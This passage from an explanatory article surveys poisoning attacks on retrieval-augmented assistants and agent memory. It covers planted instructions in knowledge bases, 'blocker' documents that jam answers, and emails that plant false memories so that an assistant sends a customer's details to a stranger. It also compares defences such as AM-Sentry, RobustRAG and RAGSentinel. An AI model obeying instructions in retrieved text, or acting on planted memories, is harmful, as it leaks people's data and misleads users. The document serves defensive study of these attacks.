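Besides false claims, a planted entry can contain instructions to the model, such as to give a certain answer or ignore other entries. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions arrive through retrieved text rather than the user's message. It can work because the model reads the entries in the same context as the operator's instructions and may not distinguish reference material from instructions it should follow.

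Zhang and colleagues planted one entry per question, each containing an instruction to give a false answer. These instructions succeeded 67% to 85% of the time on Natural Questions, a higher rate than a single PoisonedRAG passage achieved on all four models, but lower than CorruptRAG's. The entries still had to be retrieved to work, and the retriever selected them for 90% of the questions.

A planted instruction can do more damage than a false fact if the assistant can act. Suppose the shop lets its assistant issue refunds and send emails. A false refund period could make it refuse a valid claim, while an attacker could plant an instruction to send a customer's details to a stranger. The entry containing the instruction needn't include any false statement, so checking its facts wouldn't expose it. But orders to a language model are out of place on a help page, whereas a false refund rule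 looks like any other refund rule. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that detected planted instructions reliably.

Some attacks plant commands in the knowledge base. Xu and colleagues classify several of these attacks as knowledge poisoning because the attacker's first step is to write to it.

### Entries that stop the system from answering

An attacker may only want to stop the assistant from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*. They show that one planted "blocker" document can make a system decline to answer a particular question, seemingly because it lacks relevant information or because answering would be unsafe.

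If this happened to the refund question, the shop might not suspect an attack. Assistants often decline for good reasons, and an employee would probably look for a missing entry rather than an extra one. Many safety tests also treat declining as the cautious choice. Shafran and colleagues found that existing safety metrics for language models don't capture their vulnerability to jamming. The shop could detect jamming by regularly asking questions whose answers it knows are in the store, and investigating when the assistant stops answering them.

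### Who can write to a real store

According to *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), knowledge poisoning requires only the ability to write to the database. The difficulty of getting write access depends on the database, and the attack experiments mostly assume the attacker already has it. Lu and colleagues state that they did not test whether an attacker could get this access in a real system, and they planted nothing in a public or commercial service.

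The simplest way to plant a false fact in a company's knowledge base is for an employee with editing rights to change an existing page. The employee could change 60 to 6 on the help page, and the false figure would look credible because the page would keep its source, author and place in the search results. An outsider has to use a channel such as tickets, reviews or supplier documents. The retriever may treat a ticket like any other entry, but the ticket's record can still show that a customer wrote it, which gives the company a reason to keep tickets out of answers about policy.

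Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, although other editors remove many false changes. Zou and colleagues cite a study of training-data poisoning that conservatively estimated an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A knowledge base built from a copy of Wikipedia keeps whatever the articles contained when they were copied, even if an editor corrects the page an hour later. Because the software splits articles into passages, it could in principle retrieve a false passage from an article on another subject, though the passage would look more out of place to Wikipedia's editors there.

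Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but the model sees it only if a search engine returns it. The retrievers in these experiments ranked passages by how similar their embeddings were to the question's. Commercial search engines also use other signals, such as links from other sites, so a page that closely matches a question can still rank low. The near-perfect retrieval rates from the experiments therefore don't carry over to web search. An attacker has a better chance with questions that few other pages answer.

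### The dispute over the Pravda network

That last condition is central to the best-known dispute about a real case, which concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was flooding the web with articles to influence chatbots.

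Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this explanation later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* In their small test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. They suggest that the chatbots referred to these sites because of data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage for a search to find.

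NewsGuard's figure of a third is not the rate for ordinary questions, because NewsGuard tested false claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts were leading. The lower figures come from only a few prompts, which may have missed subjects on which the network has more influence.

The explanations are also compatible. In a data void, even the k-th-ranked genuine page matches the question poorly, so a planted page can be retrieved without matching it closely. The chatbot would give the same answer whether the network filled such gaps deliberately or by publishing in great volume. To show that the network's pages caused an answer, someone would have to remove them from the search results and ask again, which only the companies that run the chatbots can easily do. If the chatbot still repeated the claim, it might have learned it in training.

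## False facts in an assistant's own memory

A planted web page can mislead an assistant only while searches return it, unless the assistant saves a claim from the page as a memory. The saved claim can then affect later conversations even after the page has disappeared.

Suppose Ortiz, who maintains the shop's help pages, uses an assistant that reads email and saves memories. The shop sends claims for damaged parcels to its carrier. A stranger emails Ortiz that the carrier's address for claims has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. Three weeks later Ortiz asks the assistant to file a claim, and it sends a customer's name and home address to the stranger. Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested attacks much like this one in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026).

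### How an email becomes a memory

In a typical system, the false address passes through four steps:

1. The assistant reads the email. Its context includes the sender and the date.
2. A language model extracts what seems useful and shortens it to "The carrier's claims address is B".
3. Software stores this sentence with its embedding, and often with tags or links to related memories.
4. In a later session, the retriever finds the sentence, and the software adds it to the context with Ortiz's request.

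The second step drops the sender. The email showed only that somebody claimed the address had changed, but the memory states the new address as a fact about the carrier. When the assistant later retrieves that memory, it looks the same as an address that Ortiz typed in.

Shortening can also turn an outsider's claim into a user's wish. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the claim as the user's preference and leak every later invoice too. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit* (d'Oleire Uquillas) imagines an assistant that goes on a shopping spree because it misremembered a comment from the chat service Discord.

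Some systems, such as Letta, store whole interactions instead of shortening them. This may preserve the sender's name, but it also preserves any planted instruction word for word. Systems also differ in which component writes the memories. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model that talks to the user writes them with a tool. Mem0 is a separate memory manager that reads the conversation and selects what to keep. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) points out that by the time such a manager runs, the assistant has already taken in the harmful text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) identifies four channels for writing memories and nine structural weaknesses that let attackers exploit these channels.

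A false memory can also lead the assistant to save more memories. After filing the claim, Ortiz's assistant might save "Sent the damage claim to the carrier at B". This is an accurate record of what the assistant did, and it comes directly from the assistant's own session. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the original memory stays in the store, from propagation, where later sessions write new memories that contain the false claim. If Ortiz deletes the original, the assistant can still get the wrong address from the record of the sent claim.

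### When memories contradict each other

The assistant already had the carrier's real address, A. A memory system can handle the contradiction in four ways:

| Method | If the address really changed | If the new address is false |
|---|---|---|
| Append the new memory | The retriever may still return A | The retriever may return B |
| Overwrite the old memory | Only the correct address remains | The system loses the real address |
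| Let old memories expire | A eventually drops out | A may drop out before B |
| Ask the user | Ortiz has to confirm the change | Ortiz can reject it |

Pulipaka and colleagues' formal description of memory uses appending:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

Here M is the set of memories, U is the new input and W is what the memory writer extracts from U. The rule never removes A, so both addresses are candidates in every search, as the shop's two refund rules were.

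*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each memory a trust score that falls with age, so that memories expire when their score drops below a threshold and the retriever ignores them. Suppose the score halves every year and the threshold is 0.5. A real address saved a year ago with a score of 0.9 now scores 0.45, so the retriever ignores it, while a false address saved yesterday with a score of 0.6 passes. Expiry can therefore favour the false address at first, although the false address eventually expires too.

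Torres and colleagues found no existing benchmark that suited assistants whose information keeps changing, so they built one. Each assistant processes five simulated working days of emails, meetings and calendar events, some of which change earlier ones, for instance by extending a deadline. The test then checks whether the assistant can recall both unchanged and changed facts and carry out tasks that depend on each kind. An assistant that rejected every change would fail this test, even though it would be safe from the stranger's email.

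### Writing a memory and acting on it later

An attack succeeds only if the system writes the false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) defines success separately for each stage, because a high rate at one stage can hide failures at another. If a system writes 98% of planted memories, retrieves 90% of them and acts on 60% of those it retrieves, the attack succeeds 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 53% of the time.

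Early work assumed that the attacker could already write to the agent's memory. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker puts entries directly into the memory or knowledge base, and they take effect when a request contains a chosen trigger of two to six tokens. The tests used 20 poisoned entries for a driving agent, four for a question-answering agent and two for a health-record agent. An attacker may therefore need only a few entries, but the tests don't show how an outsider would add them.

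*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no such access. The attacker is an ordinary user whose questions lead the agent to save harmful records, which then affect other users. Sunil and colleagues cite success rates of over 95% for writing the records and over 70% for the later attack on most datasets. The attack depends on users sharing a memory, as hospital staff might, so the paper recommends isolating memories and authenticating users. Neither measure would protect Ortiz, whose assistant reads the stranger's email from Ortiz's own inbox.

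GhostWriter, an attack by Torres and colleagues, uses emails and calendar invitations to plant false memories in an assistant. They tested 16 scenarios five times each on five memory systems, each with four language models. The systems saved about 98% of the planted memories, and about 60% later changed the assistant's behaviour. ExpeL, which stores past action plans as examples rather than facts, had the lowest rates of changed behaviour, from 28% to 63%. But it followed ordinary injected instructions 92% of the time, so its design protects against only some attacks.

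The planted text could be worded as a false fact or a polite request rather than a command. When Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for injected instructions, it detected 85% of the strongly worded messages but only 6% of those worded in these two ways.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models with 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 saved 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence its later actions, so newer models differ greatly at this stage. Over all three stages, in systems with a separate memory manager, the planted memories had the intended effect in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of conversational behaviour.

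MemoryDojo follows an assistant through many later tasks after a single planted message. Yang and colleagues count both the runs in which the harmful behaviour occurs at least once and the share of later sessions in which it occurs. For example, if there are two runs with ten later sessions each, and the behaviour occurs in three sessions of one run and none of the other, it occurs in half of the runs but only 15% of the sessions. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Adapting the planted text to each system raised success by about 2% to 31%.

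### When the memory already contains genuine records

Sunil and colleagues suspected that MINJA's results depended on a nearly empty memory. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, trying to make it return one patient's data when a clinician asked about another. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Genuine memories beforehand | Memories retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
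|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The last two rows also used four attack messages instead of two, but that change alone made little difference.

The agent retrieved memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A planted record mentioned two patient numbers, while the clinician's question and the genuine records about that patient mentioned one. The genuine records were therefore closer to the question, so the agent retrieved them instead of the planted ones. When it retrieved more memories, the planted ones were included again.

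Sunil and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their inference that the attack would be very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records, because two of the six genuine memories concerned the targeted patient. If nobody had asked about a patient before, the memory would hold only unrelated entries, which Zou and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia showed offer little protection. Sunil and colleagues also used one pair of patients and one question, and a retriever that compares embeddings might rank the records differently.

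GhostWriter's results are further evidence that genuine memories don't always help, since every attack started from a store with a week of ordinary messages. Checking the facts elsewhere may protect better. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant memories that ranked highly, but a model that could look up the true value with a tool often gave that value anyway. Ortiz's assistant could likewise look up the claims address on the carrier's website.

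### Delayed effects

A University of Regina researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary in an article that Stuff, a technology site, republished from The Conversation. They examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks. Some agents behaved normally for much of the interaction and showed the effect of the attack only later. Attacks that waited for a trigger or shifted behaviour slowly could escape tests that judged each step separately. In some runs, the behaviour became more worrying and then less so before the attack took effect. The article provides evidence about when attacks take effect but gives no success rates.

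A short test can miss a planted memory. If Ortiz files a damage claim in one session out of 50, a tester who watches ten ordinary sessions has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing the assistant use the false address. A test that asks the assistant to file a claim would be much more likely to reveal the false address.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 examples from 31 companies. These companies used "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with asking for a summary, the request included an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business rather than a hacker or scammer.

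These counts include attempts that may have failed. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own Copilot. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia says that attackers don't yet use the technique broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. Both accounts can be right, since he doesn't mean businesses promoting themselves when he refers to attackers. Any count would also miss planted memories that nobody has noticed.

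### Screening memories before and after saving

Origin labels, which are like the provenance fields described earlier, let software treat Ortiz's own statements differently from a stranger's. Signing each memory adds little here, because the assistant's own memory-writing software would sign the false address. Filters for unusual memories fail when a forgery looks ordinary or when the attacker plants many similar ones, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out.

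AM-Sentry, the defence by Torres and colleagues, combines origin with other scores. In its middle setting, a language model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 for origin (o), trust (r), type (t) and usefulness (u). Software then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

and saves the memory if U, its overall usefulness, is above 0.4 and V, its vulnerability, is below 0.6. Suppose three proposed memories come from an untrusted email (o = 0.2), with low trust (r = 0), but would be essential if true (u = 1). U is then 0.6 for all of them.

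| Proposed memory | t | V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to copy an outsider on every claim | 1.0 | 0.80 | Reject |
| New claims address | 0.1 | 0.08 | Save |
| Refund period of 6 days | 0.0 | 0.00 | Save |

The formula can stop instructions from strangers, but it gives every statement of fact a V of 0, whatever its source. This may be one reason the setting still let in at least 70% of the planted memories with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

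The strictest setting uses seven scores and rejects any memory that seems likely to change the assistant's behaviour harmfully. It also scores contradictions with existing memories, but a complete contradiction lowers the final score by at most 0.1. A second model then checks whether the proposed memory manipulated the first. This setting reduced the average admission rate for planted memories to 15% with three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%. Screening retrieved memories as well brought the overall attack success rate below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama.

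The defence made the assistant only slightly less useful in the work-week test. With A-Mem, one of the memory systems, the overlap between the assistant's answers and the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the affected configurations. The drop was larger with Llama because it also blocked legitimate memories. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

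Another gap involves Microsoft's buttons, whose prepared requests reach the assistant as if the user had typed them. AM-Sentry gives user statements an origin score of 1, which makes V zero even for an instruction. The software would have to label text from links separately from text the user types.

The trust scores in Sunil and colleagues' defence depend heavily on the model that assigns them. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 proposed memories, which kept out poisoned memories but left the store empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 memories, 54 of them poisoned, and gave them all the maximum score of 1.0, so filtering by trust score at retrieval would have removed none. Judging each memory separately can also miss attacks that combine fragments which look harmless on their own. *DriftGuard* (2026) instead measures how much a retrieved memory changes the assistant's output.

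### Holding a memory until the user confirms it

Quarantine keeps a suspicious memory out of use until someone checks it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes such a proposal from the security company Forcepoint. Software records each memory's source and whether the user has confirmed it, and computes a risk score, which rises if the text is meant to set future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar contact. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the software keeps the old one and holds the new one for confirmation.

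The question to Ortiz should show both addresses and the email's sender, so that Ortiz can call the carrier on a number the shop already has. If the assistant asked about every memory, users would soon tire of it and might start approving changes without reading them. Forcepoint proposes giving more weight to payment instructions, bank details and security contacts, where a false memory could do the most damage.

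Kasabji also recommends that a person approve irreversible actions such as payments and contracts. If the shop applied this rule to messages containing customer data, Ortiz could stop the claim from going to the stranger even after the false address had entered memory, but only by noticing that the address was new.

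## Defences that limit the harm of a false entry

Ortiz can confirm a new claims address because few memories are that important, but nobody could confirm every support ticket that enters the shop's knowledge base. The shop can still limit the harm from a planted refund rule by acting when text enters the knowledge base, when the retriever selects entries, or when the model writes its answer.

In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of 64 attack papers describe attacks that start at the store, but all except 4 of the 56 defence papers defend later steps. Two of those four trace a wrong answer back to its passages, and Proof-Carrying Answers checks entries when the system answers. Only D-RAG controls what may enter the store, using an expert vote. Of the other 52 defence papers, 12 act during retrieval, 21 act after it, and 19 protect confidential data.

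These counts are a rough guide because the survey counts each paper once, under its main contribution, and experts chose nearly all of its 135 papers from 552 eligible ones. Companies also restrict who can edit their documents but don't publish papers about it, so the counts are better evidence of a shortage of research than of a shortage of protection.

### Deciding what may enter

In August, OWASP (2026), an organisation of security specialists, published its latest list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is still first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the list also includes data and model poisoning and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. According to Eric (2026) in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a Chinese-language article on poisoned knowledge bases, the poisoning entry covers how untrusted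 text enters and stays in the data a system relies on, including while software collects, converts and stores it. The vector entry covers tampering with similarity scores, search filters or the separation between customers' data.

The previous edition already covered both risks. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* included embedding data in its definition of poisoning, and OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommended detailed access controls and a strict partition between datasets in a vector database. That advice is mainly about who can read which data. The shop also needs rules about who can write, and about which questions each source may answer. They might look like this:

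| Source | Who can write | Check before entry | May answer questions about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages | Customer service | A second employee approves each change | Refunds, prices, delivery |
| Product manuals | Suppliers | An employee compares the new version with the old one | Using the product |
| Support tickets | Any customer | Software removes personal data | Known faults and fixes |
| Web pages | Anyone | The site is on the shop's list | General product information |

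Under these rules, the competitor's ticket about a 6-day refund period can enter the store but can't affect an answer about refunds, because the retriever skips tickets for such questions. The filter needs only the source field in each entry's record. However, it also excludes any useful exception that appears in a ticket but that nobody has added to the help pages.

Eric tested what happens without such a check, using a refund policy that gave customers 30 days. An outside editor changed it to 180 days, and nobody reviewed the change. The software that rebuilt the searchable text used the newest version that hadn't been withdrawn, whether or not it had been approved, so the false policy reached the model in all five runs. This result followed from the setup, which had one policy document and retrieved one passage, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. A rebuild that accepted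 only approved versions would have excluded the 180-day policy.

Reviews can fail too. Eric describes reviewers who check a file's format but not its content, author or scope, and websites that change owners but keep the previous owner's high trust score. A reviewer who doesn't know the right refund period may also miss a 6 that should be 60.

### Filters for unusual text

Once a false entry is in the store, software can try to recognise it among the retrieved passages. One family of filters looks for text with high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts it poorly. These filters can catch attacks that add strings of odd tokens to raise a passage's rank. According to Xu and colleagues, RAGuard combines perplexity with similarity, while GMTP hides words and checks the probability a model assigns to them.

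These filters work only if false text looks unusual. "Refunds within 6 days of delivery" is as ordinary as the true rule, and a model can easily predict it. Xu and colleagues describe a signal mismatch in which many defences still look for anomalies, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits the rest of the collection. A strict filter may also remove genuine entries that look odd, such as a table of part numbers.

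Other filters compare the passages with one another. TrustRAG (the 2025 defence, not the blockchain system) looks for weakly supported passages by clustering, which groups texts whose embeddings are close together. Clustering doesn't show which passages are planted. Five planted near-copies of a false rule form a tight group, but so do three genuine copies of a manual. A help page that Ortiz corrected this morning can stand apart from the other passages just as a single planted one does.

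### Weighting sources by credibility

A system can also weight sources by credibility, as RA-RAG does, or look for a majority of passages that are consistent with one another, as ReliabilityRAG does.

Weights alone may not be enough. In a simplified example, the help page has a weight of 0.9, each ticket has a weight of 0.2, and the system adds up the weights behind each answer. The help page gives "60 days" a score of 0.9. Four tickets with "6 days" give that answer a score of only 0.8, but a fifth raises it to 1.0, so the system answers "6 days". An attacker who can submit one ticket can probably submit five. The shop could prevent this by counting all tickets together as one source, which would cap their combined score at 0.2.

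Credibility also doesn't tell the system whether a rule is current, as SmartVector's preference for old official policies showed.

### Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge

Astute RAG reconciles the retrieved passages with what the model learned in training. If a passage names the wrong capital of Germany, the correct answer learned in training gives good grounds to reject it. Quan and colleagues group TrustRAG with Astute RAG and say that such methods break down when the model learned nothing reliable about the subject or when the false passage agrees with something it learned wrongly.

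The shop's refund rule meets both conditions. The model's training data probably doesn't include the shop's policy, but it does include many shops that give 30 days. The model would have little basis for rejecting a planted passage that claimed the limit was still 30 days, and might even use it instead of the true rule. Experiments with questions about capitals and film stars therefore probably overstate how well these methods would protect a company's private facts.

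### Giving each passage one vote

Retrieved passages normally all share one context, so a single planted passage can change how the model treats the others. RobustRAG, the system introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), prevents this by splitting the passages into groups, usually of one passage each, and having the model answer from each group separately. A planted passage can then affect only one of the answers.

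Suppose the assistant reads ten passages this way. Seven lead to the answer "60 days", one leads to "30 days", and two lead to "I don't know". If an attacker can replace any c passages, the worst choice is to take votes away from "60 days" and give them to "30 days". The true answer stays ahead when

7 − c > 1 + c

so it is safe for c up to 2.

| Passages replaced | Votes for 60 days | Votes for 30 days |
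|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

A new falsehood such as "6 days" starts with no votes, so the attacker would need four passages to outvote the correct value. An error already in the store is easier to promote, which is another reason to retire stale entries.

Xiang and colleagues mainly consider a slightly different attacker, who can add passages but can't alter the genuine ones. The system reads the top k passages, so k′ planted ones push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones. The attacker can write anything in the planted passages and place them at any rank, and knows the question, the store, the model's weights and every detail of the defence.

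To certify an answer, software counts the votes of the k − k′ genuine passages that are sure to remain. The answer is safe if it leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes. In the example, suppose the three lowest-ranked passages are the two that led to "I don't know" and one that led to "60 days". Three planted passages could displace these, leaving 6 genuine votes against 1. This lead of 5 is greater than 3, so the answer is safe against three added passages, although it wasn't safe against an attacker who could replace any three.

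### From votes to written answers

Voting works for multiple-choice questions. In free text, "60 days" and "You have sixty days to return it" are the same answer, but software that compares whole sentences would count them separately. RobustRAG's main solution is to count keywords:

1. The model answers from each passage alone, or says that it doesn't know.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so repeating a word doesn't help the attacker.
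3. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers. The threshold is the smaller of αn and β, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3.
4. The model answers the question from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage.

Suppose one planted passage replaces one of the two passages that led to "I don't know". Nine passages now yield answers, so the threshold is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept. "60 days" appears in seven, so it is always kept. "6 days" can appear only in the answer from the planted passage, so it is always dropped. "30 days" already appears in one answer, so the attacker can get it kept by adding a second.

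The certificate has to cover both outcomes, so software runs the last step once with "60 days" alone and once with both periods, and certifies the answer only if the model gets it right both times. The number of combinations to test doubles with each keyword the attacker can influence, and Xiang and colleagues count the certification as failed when there are more than 15 such keywords.

Keywords lose too much of a long answer, so RobustRAG uses another method for biographies and similar texts. The model predicts each next token separately from each passage, and software adds up the probabilities. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the token the model would write without any passages, which the attacker can't influence. Unlike keyword counting, this method needs the model's token probabilities as well as its answers.

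### What RobustRAG certifies

Xiang and colleagues tested the system on passages from Google Search, with ten passages per question and one planted. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is sure to answer correctly whatever the planted passage contains. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with majority voting on the multiple-choice questions and keyword counting on the others:

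| Questions | Correct without defence or attack | Correct with RobustRAG, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, open answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |

Mistral 7B had a certified accuracy of 71% on the multiple-choice questions. Certified accuracy ranged from 31% to 38% on open RealtimeQA questions and from 26% to 36% on Natural Questions, across both models and both ways of combining answers. Each set had 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

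A certified accuracy of 38% is the minimum under attack. The other 62% of answers include some that were wrong without an attack and some that may be safe, although the software couldn't prove it. When Xiang and colleagues ran two known attacks against Mistral with keyword counting, it still answered 72% of the open RealtimeQA questions correctly. Without the defence, accuracy fell to 5% under one attack and 16% under the other. Accuracy against the worst possible attacker lies between 38% and 72%.

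Certification also requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, so the shop can use it to measure a defence on test questions, but not to check whether the answer a customer has just received is safe.

RobustRAG took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval, even with ten runs, because each run reads only one passage. Putting passages into larger groups improves the answers but weakens the guarantee. With Mistral and the token-by-token method, groups of three passages removed a 7-point loss of accuracy but lowered the certified share.

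Isolating passages from one another lowers accuracy most on questions that need more than one passage. For example, a model can't work out the last day to return an order if it sees only the order record or only the refund rule. In tests without an attack by Quan and colleagues, RobustRAG answered 55% to 57% of HotpotQA questions correctly, while undefended systems answered 71% to 76% correctly. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into parts and applying RobustRAG to each part.

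### RAGSentinel and the majority direction

RAGSentinel, which Quan and colleagues published in August 2026, removes suspicious passages and then lets the model read the rest together. It measures how each passage changes the activations of a separate encoder:

1. The encoder reads the question alone, then the question with each passage. The difference between the two lists of activations is the passage's shift.
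2. Software keeps the positions in the list that respond most to the passages and shortens unusually large shifts.
3. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the subject that all the passages share.
4. It finds the centre of what remains, and scores each passage by how far its direction differs from the centre and from its nearest neighbours.
5. It discards the passages with the highest scores and gives the model at most half of the original set.

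The centre in the fourth step is a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. A few extreme values can't move it far. For the numbers 2, 2, 3, 3 and 20, the average is 6, but the median is 3.

The encoder can detect that a passage conflicts with most of the others, but not whether it is false, since a true passage among false ones would conflict in the same way. Quan and colleagues therefore overstate what the encoder can detect when they argue that a false claim leaves a trace in it that an attacker can't erase by rewording the claim.

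Quan and colleagues prove that no planted passage gets through if honest passages are in the majority and the false ones are far enough from them in the encoder's activations. They acknowledge that some false documents may not meet this distance condition. RobustRAG's certificate has no such condition on how an encoder represents false text.

The experiments compare several defences under the same conditions, with ten passages and one planted by the black-box PoisonedRAG attack. The table shows results for Mistral 7B. One defence, InstructRAG, has the model explain its reasoning so that it can disregard misleading passages.

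| Defence | Natural Questions, correct without attack | Natural Questions, attack success | HotpotQA, correct without attack | HotpotQA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| InstructRAG | 72% | 40% | 71% | 52% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 18% | 68% | 17% |
| Astute RAG | 69% | 10% | 68% | 17% |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 11% | 57% | 30% |
| RAGSentinel | 69% | 4% | 68% | 9% |

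RAGSentinel has the lowest attack success in both sets, but takes about twice as long as an undefended system. Its advantage is less clear with Llama 3.1 8B. When there was no attack, it lowered accuracy from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO. Under attack on Natural Questions, it kept attack success to 3% but answered only 68% of questions correctly, while TrustRAG had 9% attack success and answered 80% correctly.

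The choice between these two defences depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a false refund period could lead to a lawsuit, the shop might accept more unanswered questions or other wrong answers to avoid it. For questions about how to clean a coffee machine, TrustRAG's extra correct answers would probably matter more.

### When honest passages don't outnumber false ones

Voting and consensus methods need a majority, so they may fail even when most passages are genuine. Xiang and colleagues divide genuine passages into those that help answer the question and those that contain nothing useful. Only the useful ones can outvote a planted passage, and a reader with no other knowledge couldn't do better.

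Zhang and colleagues found that useful passages can be scarce even for ordinary questions. With two useful passages, one planted passage is outvoted 2 to 1, but two planted passages produce a tie.

RAGSentinel's results with more planted passages fit this explanation. When two of the ten passages were planted, attack success stayed below 14% on all three question sets. With four planted, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one, even though the other six were genuine. With five, accuracy on Natural Questions was 31%. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten passages are false.

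The main comparison is limited because the defences in the table faced only one planted passage per question, while the original PoisonedRAG attack planted five. An attacker who can submit one ticket can often submit more, so the shop needs to restrict how many entries one person can add. Xiang and colleagues also recommend reducing the number of planted passages during retrieval, before RobustRAG combines the answers.

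Splitting documents makes the problem worse, because both systems count passages rather than authors. When passages overlap, one false sentence in a planted document can occupy two of the ten places. The shop could use the source identifiers it already stores to give each document one vote, but an attacker can still submit several documents under different names.

### Attackers who know the defence

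A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once an attacker designs text to avoid it. Xiang and colleagues note that stronger attacks have overturned many claims in AI security, so they wanted a guarantee that covers every possible planted passage. According to Xu and colleagues, few of the defences in their survey were tested against an attacker who knew how they worked, though RobustRAG is one of the exceptions.

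Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel against three attacks, each aimed at a different part of its filter. The attacker knew every step of the method and planted passages that seemed likely to pass. Attack success rose only slightly, for example from 8% to at most 11% on HotpotQA.

The attacker could not run the encoder or see its activations, but this may be the assumption most likely to fail. RAGSentinel's default encoder, BGE-M3, is freely available, so an attacker who guessed that the shop used it could test passages before submitting them. The shop could keep its choice of encoder secret, and the method worked about as well with three others. Even so, Quan and colleagues list an attacker with access to the encoder as an open problem. Until someone tests such an attack, the 11% is an estimate for attackers who know the method but have to guess how the encoder will respond.

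Xu and colleagues recommend testing every control separately against an attacker who knows all of its non-secret details. They also suggest relying less on how text looks and more on its provenance, its effect across many questions, and its causal influence on the answer.

No paper in the survey mainly aims to prevent slanted answers across a whole subject. The two defences with broad targets protect private data. RobustRAG and RAGSentinel assess the passages retrieved for one question at a time, so they could miss a collection of genuine opinion pieces that someone has promoted to favour one side. If most of the retrieved passages favour that side, the vote will too.

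### When only one source holds the truth

Consensus defences can also reject a correct entry that no other entry supports. Suppose the shop has just published the 60-day rule. Among ten retrieved passages, the new help page gives 60 days, four older passages give 30, and five mention no period. "30 days" wins a simple vote 4 to 1, even though nobody has attacked the knowledge base. RAGSentinel might remove the new page as an outlier.

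RobustRAG's keyword method handles this case differently. Five passages yield an answer, so the threshold is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and both "60 days" and "30 days" survive. The model then has to choose between them without dates or sources. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank and timestamps because an attacker can manipulate them.

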